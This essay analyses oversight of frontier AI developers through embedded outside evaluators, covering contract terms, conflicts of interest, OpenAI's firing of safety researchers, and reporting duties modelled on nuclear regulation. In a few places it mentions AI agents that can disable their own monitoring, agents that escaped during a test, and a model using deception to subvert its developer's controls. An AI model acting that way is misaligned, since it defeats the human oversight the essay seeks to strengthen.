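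The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 give METR control over its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. That should make the team better informed, but it could also produce the closeness that the NRC tries to prevent by rotating its inspectors.

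Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, as NDTV reports:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly scoped investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar rights to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review. Starting a new evaluator on a small task is reasonable, but Anthropic will make that decision after reading SecureBio's criticism of Anthropic. A body that was not the subject of the criticism could make the decision more credibly.

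In November 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation on frontier AI should include embedded evaluators. A legal requirement could stop a company from ending the practice, but its wording would determine whether the company could still replace an evaluator it disliked.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators set out what they wanted in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, which had more than 200 signatories by October. Its main conditions address different ways in which a company might gain influence:

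- Ownership: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator. A subsidiary could hardly publish a report that its parent's directors opposed.
- Other business: the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Otherwise the company could answer a bad report by cancelling an unrelated contract.
- Payment: no payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.
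- Findings: the evaluator should control them.
- Access: it should be broad, since control over a report is worth little if the company shows the evaluator only its best work.
- Transparency: companies should limit the scope of their NDAs, which otherwise may cover the findings too.
- Retaliation: evaluators should have protection from it.

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the conditions on other business and payment. These conditions allow an ordinary fixed fee, which many evaluators need to survive. They also let the company choose its evaluator, so a company could meet every condition above and still look for the qualified organisation with the most lenient reports.

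Apollo Research has published norms for its own conduct. One requires anyone with a financial interest in an organisation to stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it. This prevents a researcher from profiting if a favourable report raises the company's share price, but it does not affect Apollo's own interest in being invited back. Another rules out work that would misrepresent Apollo's research or results. This gives Apollo a reason to refuse a contract under which the company could remove a bad finding and leave the good ones.

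Apollo also shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. This protects companies without reducing Apollo's independence, though it leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* focuses on specific safety claims, which helps independence because the evaluator and the company can agree on what would count against a claim before anyone knows the answer.

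### Faculty's other ties to Anthropic

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

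Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. It said that the urgency justified direct funding, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for evaluators' access or reporting.

Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The group is meant to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in businesses. WFAE reports that the companies' press releases on the evaluation deal did not mention this potential conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, and Accenture pointed to the press releases.

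The arrangement seems to fail the letter's condition on other significant business. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's consultants could find it harder to sell Claude to a bank. US law has restricted a similar combination in accounting since 2002 by barring auditors from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit.

Faculty has some points in its favour. Its parent, Accenture, is large enough to withstand losing one client, while losing access to a leading developer could cripple a small evaluator. The partnership is also not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were "critical". However, the reporting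 terms were still open, and outsiders could not yet judge whether Faculty would publish a finding that hurt Accenture's sales. A published rule separating Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude would help, as would a promise that the evaluators' pay does not depend on those sales.

### Payment and the refusal of it

METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Tom's Hardware reports that METR's money comes from individual donors, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Forgoing company payment has become much easier for METR than for most evaluators. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

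OpenAI says it offers outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the result. This lets smaller organisations take part, whereas if all such work were unpaid, only the few with rich donors could.

Payment can depend on the result even if the contract rules that out. Suppose an evaluator earns a fixed $1 million a year from a company, and its contract has a 90% chance of renewal after a mild report but a 50% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report costs it $400,000 in expected income, even though the company pays every invoice in full. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

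Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the evaluator. The money would still come from the industry, as it does at the NRC, but a company could no longer punish a particular report by withholding payment.

An auditor that refuses payment can still have an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies it audits. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". If a company ended both, METR would keep its donors, but its reports would lose much of their value. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

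Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money better than the one about personal ties. In November, METR publicly criticised Anthropic for understating how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, which is some evidence against the charge.

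A company can also influence the text of an evaluation it doesn't pay for. Tom's Guide reports that when METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version.

| | NRC resident inspector | Faculty at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The NRC | Anthropic | Anthropic, though METR can decline |
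| Who pays | The government, which bills the operator | Anthropic, for now | METR, from its own funds |
| Who can end access | The NRC; the operator cannot | Presumably either side | Presumably either side |
| Who controls conclusions | The NRC | Undecided when Anthropic announced the deal | METR, subject to narrow redactions |

Under Anthropic's definition of independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than Faculty does. The operational part is hard for any evaluator to meet while working on the company's computers, unless someone other than the company guarantees access.

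### Observers and exclusive evaluators

To prevent leaks, AI companies have discussed measures that would restrict evaluators, such as company observers and a ban on working at two laboratories at once.

An observer can notice an evaluator photographing a screen or opening files unrelated to the assessment. The observer can also explain an unfamiliar system and save the evaluator a day of working it out. These may be good reasons to accept an observer for work on source code.

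Observers are a bigger problem in interviews than in code reviews, because an engineer who believes that managers ignored a warning will be reluctant to say so in front of a colleague who reports to those managers. METR therefore asked in October that developers allow private staff interviews, and the NRC's rule on acoustic privacy has the same purpose. An observer at an interview also adds little protection if the contract already bars the evaluator from publishing employees' statements without separate confirmation, as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does. A company could send observers to the code reviews but not to the interviews.

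The case for exclusivity is that evaluators remember what they learn. An evaluator may learn at one company that a certain measurement during training predicts trouble later. If the evaluator then asks a rival's engineers whether they track that measurement, the question reveals the idea. This can happen without a security breach or any intent to harm, and the first company would probably never find out.

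A ban on working at more than one company restricts an auditing organisation less if it applies to individuals than if it applies to the whole organisation. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. If it kept six people at each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report and none could work at two, it would need 24 people, about half its staff, which would be difficult but perhaps possible. A ban on the whole organisation would limit METR to one company.

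Such a ban would also make the evaluator more dependent on the company. An organisation that works at four companies can survive losing one, but an exclusive evaluator would have no other company to work at. The company would gain protection against leaks and, whether or not it wanted this, more influence over the report.

A waiting period would stop evaluators from moving straight from one company to a rival, which a ban on simultaneous work would still allow. But if evaluators spent three months at a company and then had to wait six before starting at the next, they would be available for only a third of the time, which is too little for most fields with a shortage of experts.

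Anthropic's agreement with METR restricts information instead of requiring exclusivity, so METR can work with several developers. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. The team therefore sees less than an exclusive evaluator might. For many questions about monitoring or incident reports, this seems better than exclusivity because the missing information matters less than the freedom to leave.

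The NRC avoids much of the problem because it inspects every plant itself. Its inspectors can compare what they learn within an agency that does not compete with the companies it inspects.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also weaken an assessment through the employees who speak to the assessors. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026.

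*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) includes a post by Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

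According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, and invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

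OpenAI rejects this account. In an October 9 statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They denied that the researchers were fired for raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They also said the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

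Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Contact with outsiders therefore seems to have played some part in OpenAI's decision to fire them, and the two sides may agree on that. They dispute whether the contact broke the rules, what else happened, and whether OpenAI used the contact as an excuse.

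Nobody has publicly established what information the three shared, who received it, or whether the recipient was already entitled to see it under its own agreement. OpenAI has not published its investigation or specified the breach of trust, and says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a normal policy, and a detailed explanation could expose the information OpenAI wanted to protect. A company with a weak case would have the same reason to stay silent, so its silence is poor evidence for either side. No public evidence shows that METR leaked anything it received.

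The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Balesni said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who cannot tell what Korbak did wrong does not know how to avoid it, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Whistleblower law may protect an employee who reports a danger to an authority, but it is not clear that it covers one who answers an evaluator's routine question.

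The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would also protect the company, because it could cite the broken rule without publishing the secret. The rules could, for example, let employees answer any question within an assessment's agreed scope and list the few subjects that need approval first.

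Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

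## What the law can require whatever the contract says

Suppose an assessor working inside an AI company finds that some of its AI agents can switch off the system that monitors them. The head of security agrees the flaw exists, but thinks no agent could exploit it before a fix due in three months. The assessor thinks one could exploit it next week. The confidentiality agreement covers everything the assessor has learned at the company, including this finding, and allows disclosure only when the law requires it.

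The assessor can keep raising concerns inside the company, up to the board if someone arranges a meeting. To warn a regulator or the public, the assessor needs a legal rule outside the contract. That rule may require the assessor to report or only permit it.

### When a report is "required by law"

Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, it matters whether a statute requires assessors to report serious dangers or only permits them to. One excerpt allows an assessor to make "disclosures required by law or court order", which would cover a mandatory report without anyone having to ask first. The excerpts contain no similar exception for voluntary warnings to an authority, so a statute that only permitted reports would help only if it also overrode the contract.

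Even when disclosure is required, the assessor must make "diligent reasonable efforts" to limit it and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. These terms are normal for a lawsuit, where there is time to meet them, but poorly suited to a telephone call to an agency about something that might happen next week. The assessor could send only the pages that describe the flaw and ask the agency to keep them confidential. That would probably count as a reasonable effort, but a small nonprofit might not want to test it in court.

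Only the excerpt with the two-year limit on secrecy contains the exception. In the excerpt that defines confidential information broadly, the supplier agrees not to disclose it to others, with no exception stated, though the full contract may contain one elsewhere.

### The duty to report nuclear defects

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), usually called Part 21, imposes a duty to report on companies that build, own or run nuclear facilities and on suppliers of parts and services that matter for safety. Even if nothing has gone wrong yet, they must report defects and rule violations that could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public.

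Suppose a supplier's engineer notices that a batch of valves does not meet the specification in the purchase contract. Part 21 sets these deadlines:

1. The clock starts when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem.
2. The supplier has 60 days to work out whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days.
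3. If the problem could create such a hazard, the supplier must inform a director or responsible officer (an executive with authority over the work) within five working days.
4. That person must notify the NRC by fax or telephone within two days, and in writing within 30 days.

Unless there is an interim report, the rule requires that the NRC be told about the valves within about ten weeks of the engineer's memo. The written report must include the number and location of the valves in use, as far as the supplier knows, which lets the NRC find other plants with the same problem.

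The duty to notify the NRC binds the director or officer personally. Anyone who knowingly and consciously fails to give notice can face a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. A director or officer does not have to give notice if they know that someone else has already notified the NRC in writing.

Part 21 can apply to outside consultants. Its definition of a basic component includes safety-related analysis, inspection, testing and consulting services associated with the hardware, whoever performs them. A firm hired to recalculate the strength of a reactor vessel would probably be covered, but one that reviews how managers respond to complaints may not be, because its work is much less connected to the hardware.

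Where the rule applies, the duty falls on the consulting firm's executives, so an analyst who finds a crack has to rely on them to notify the NRC. A firm that cannot evaluate the problem must inform its customer or the affected plants within five working days so that they can evaluate it. If the firm and its client already disagree about the danger, this returns the decision to the client.

Companies must also state in their purchase contracts that Part 21 applies. A consultant's contract may therefore contain both a duty to report and a promise of secrecy. The duty prevails because a private agreement cannot cancel a federal regulation. An exception like OpenAI's would permit the report anyway.

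Part 21 makes clear that it does not stop people outside its scope from reporting to the NRC, which accepts collect calls from them and withholds their names where the law allows. But this provision does not release anyone from a confidentiality agreement.

### Employees, contractors and the Demski case

An NRC rule limits what nuclear employees' contracts may contain. *Employee protection* (2011), 10 CFR 50.7 in the Code of Federal Regulations, protects employees who tell the NRC or their employer about possible violations, refuse to take part in illegal practices they have pointed out, or testify before Congress. It bars any employment agreement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" these activities, including an agreement to settle an earlier complaint. A severance deal that paid an engineer extra for never contacting the NRC would presumably break this rule, even though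 the engineer could turn down the money.

The Code of Federal Regulations contained a parallel rule with nearly identical wording in July 2026. The details could still change, because a 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise all its regulations and issue the final rules within 18 months. Power Magazine reports that one resulting proposal, issued on July 1, 2026, covers several parts of the code, including Part 50, which contains the employee rule.

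The employee rule permits employees to report and gives anyone who loses a job for doing so 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. An employer may still dismiss a whistleblower for a legitimate reason, so a case can become a dispute about motives, as the dismissals at OpenAI did.

This permission is most useful when the company disagrees with the employee. Another federal rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires a plant operator to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public safety. The operator violates this duty only if it has itself recognized that implication. Managers who sincerely reject an engineer's warning therefore do not break the rule by keeping the warning to themselves, but the engineer can still report it to the NRC.

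The employee rule also applies to contractors and subcontractors, so a consulting firm may not punish its analyst for going to the NRC. The NRC (2007) gave itself the power to fine a contractor directly for retaliation. Before that, it could fine only the plant's operator.

The firm itself has much less protection against its client, as Kennedy (2005) explained for a federal appeals court in *Demski v. United States Department of Labor*. Lydia Demski owned two companies with three contracts at the Cook nuclear plant in Michigan. One contract was to maintain the plant's ice condensers, which store ice to cool steam in an accident. Demski had two offices at the plant, a security badge and a clearance. She reported serious safety problems with an ice condenser to the operator, Indiana Michigan Power, which then ended the ice condenser contract, refused her bids to continue the other two, and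 revoked her and her employees' access badges.

The Labor Department's safety agency found that Demski's complaint had merit, without considering whether she was an employee. But the nuclear whistleblower law protects only employees, and an administrative law judge, a review board and the appeals court all concluded that she was not one. The operator had hired her companies, not her, and had paid her no salary. She controlled how her companies did the work and whom they employed. She had offices at the plant, but that made little difference. Demski argued that "employee" should be read broadly because nuclear safety is so important, and Judge Kennedy replied that Congress could change the definition if it agreed.

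The court did not decide whether the operator had retaliated against her. Under its reading of the law, she would have lost even if the operator had admitted retaliating.

Protection for outside workers may differ under other statutes. Morgan Lewis' *DOL Administrative Review Board Fails to Clarify Test* (2020) explains that the Labor Department's review board had clarified which test of employment applies in nuclear cases, but not in cases under environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act. Outside workers in some industries may therefore not know whether they are protected until after they have spoken up.

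METR's team at Anthropic is in a position similar to Demski's, because METR employs and pays the team's members and decides how they work. If Anthropic ended their access after a warning, they would still be employed by METR but could no longer do their work at Anthropic.

### Who may report an AI danger

New AI laws also mainly protect employees. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the state's new act as protecting employees who raise safety concerns. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have prohibited developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unless such a law defines the protected group broadly, a court could apply the judges' reasoning about Demski to an outside evaluator, although a decision on a nuclear statute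 would not bind that court.

A wider definition would not solve the whole problem, because the usual remedies suit a dismissed employee. An official can order a company to reinstate an engineer, but it is much harder to order one to invite an evaluator to study next year's model and be as helpful as before. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection does not create a gap in liability. Such protection could stop a lawsuit over a warning, but without some guarantee of access, the evaluator could still lose the next assessment.

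A duty to report would also activate the exception in contracts like OpenAI's. So far, most such duties have fallen on developers and begun only after an incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. In Illinois, developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases.

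The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later federal bill, defines critical safety incidents in a way that might have covered that attack. The definition includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), harm from a catastrophic risk, and "loss of control" of a model. It also includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that the term does not cover agents that escape during a test.

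None of these definitions clearly covers the assessor's discovery that agents could switch off their monitoring, since no agent has done it. Part 21 is better suited to this kind of finding because it covers defects that could cause harm. The June draft came closer to covering it than SB 53. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have required developers to report a potential hazard discovered by a licensed verifier, with a penalty of $1 million for each violation. This would have made it harder for a company to ignore a warning just because it disagreed. But the company would still have made the report itself and might have described the danger in its own way.

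An assessor with a personal duty to report could describe the danger directly. The company would also see the report as less of a betrayal, because the assessor would have no choice. But an assessor who faces a penalty for silence might report every minor flaw to be safe. The company's engineers might then say less, as INPO feared would happen if its evaluations became public. A high threshold for the duty, like Part 21's "substantial safety hazard", reduces both problems. For findings below that threshold, a legal right to report that overrides the contract lets assessors use their judgement.

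### One report for the authority, another for the public

A law can also avoid much of this difficulty by requiring regular reports, so that the assessor does not have to decide whether to blow the whistle. Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of each audit report. Company executives, boards and, "in some cases", regulators would receive the full version. Other readers would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could then keep a training method from the public while still disclosing the finding that depends on it to some of the people who could act on it.

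How much this helps depends on whether the regulator receives the full report. Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have chosen differently on this point.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires an annual independent compliance audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues say takes it significantly further than the California and New York laws (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). As of December 2026, no developer has to hire an auditor under it.

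McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the reporting terms as they stood before the governor signed the bill. The developer keeps the unredacted audit report and publishes a version redacted only on grounds the bill lists. It sends the same redacted version to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, so the officials who enforce the act initially see only what the public sees. They might obtain the full report during an enforcement case, but they would first need a reason to open one, and that reason could be in a passage the developer removed.

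Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, developers could keep sensitive material from the public but would give the regulator unredacted copies, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). The regulator would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

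The bill would require two kinds of review. An annual compliance audit would check whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) notes that this framework must also cover how the company uses models internally. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The difference would matter if a company's agents could switch off their monitor and the company had never promised otherwise. The flaw might not violate the framework, but a verifier could still conclude that the framework was inadequate.

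| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in July 2026; audits required from January 2028 | Introduced in July 2026 and referred to committees |
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | For compliance audits, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years; for licensed assessments, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
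| What the authority receives | The redacted report | Unredacted copies |
| How the law limits redactions | It lists permitted grounds | The developer must justify them, and the Under Secretary may set standards for the justifications |

The justifications in the FRONTIER Act resemble the affidavits that companies file with the NRC under 10 CFR 2.390. The Under Secretary could reject a standard phrase such as "commercially sensitive" and demand a specific reason. But the bill allows, and does not require, the Under Secretary to set such standards, so the strength of this check depends on who holds the office.

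The bill also gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep its licence if it identified the weakness in a submitted report and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer failed to make them. A verifier that suspected a problem with the monitoring system would risk its business by leaving the problem out to please the developer. This could lead to defensive reports with dozens of warnings, but vague warnings alone would not protect a verifier, because it must also have recommended corrections that would have worked.

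### Weak agencies

The authority may lack the staff to understand a full audit report. An official who receives 300 pages on reinforcement learning might file them and do nothing, while the company tells the public that it has informed the government. Even the NRC, which had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant, failed to see the importance of the corrosion there.

Licensing verifiers is partly a response to this problem. King supports the approach in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because the bill leaves detailed technical standards out of the law and can adapt as capabilities and best practices change. The agency would mostly need to judge whether a verifier is competent and independent, which takes fewer specialists than testing every model itself. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a nonprofit that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The government would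 have final approval over the nonprofit's standards.

Critics of this approach ask who would judge the companies instead. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes John Curran, the state's Senate Republican leader, who said he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who may carry out audits, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations".

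The amendments seem a reasonable answer to Curran. TechNet's objection is weaker against an audit of whether a company kept its own promises than against the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments. Under the federal bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer might then look for the more favourable one. So the assessment's evidence needs to reach an agency that can compare verifiers, even if it could not do the assessment itself.

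### Leaks from government

An agency that holds full reports on several leading developers would be an attractive target for spies and thieves. The Washington Examiner reports that industry critics of the June federal draft objected to its data-sharing requirements and its "aggressive auditing regime". The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and referrals. Each additional office that holds a report needs its own secure computers and trustworthy staff.

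The bill requires rules for submitting reports securely and protecting trade secrets. It would also exempt assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk, so a competitor could not get a report just by requesting it. The criminal statute that prohibits NRC inspectors from disclosing trade secrets would also apply to the Under Secretary's staff, but not to a state attorney general's staff.

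These measures would do little against a successful hack. The best protection is to leave out secrets the agency does not need. To act on the assessor's warning, an official needs to know that agents can switch off the monitor, which agents can do so and how soon the company can fix the flaw. The model's weights and training recipe would not help. The official could also read especially sensitive pages at the company, as NRC inspectors do with INPO's evaluations, but then the agency would have no copy if the company later disputed their contents.

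### Overclaiming of secrecy

The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act would leave journalists and other outsiders little chance of obtaining the full report if they suspected a company of redacting embarrassing facts as trade secrets. Someone inside government would have to check the company's claims instead.

That check need not take many people. Suppose a company removes 200 passages from the public version and has no good reason for removing 20 of them. An official who has both versions picks 15 of the removed passages at random and compares them with the company's justifications. There is about an 81% chance that the sample includes at least one of those 20. If finding one leads to a review of all 200 and a penalty for unjustified removals, the company has good reason to be careful from the start.

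The official also has to be able to recognise an unjustified confidentiality claim. A company can describe almost any fact about its models as useful to competitors, and an official with no background in AI may not be able to tell when that is wrong. The assessor usually can, having worked with the material for weeks. A law could therefore let the assessor dispute particular redactions in the confidential version of the report, where the argument reveals nothing to the public. Under the Illinois arrangement, the officials would receive a report with 200 redactions and no full text to compare it with.
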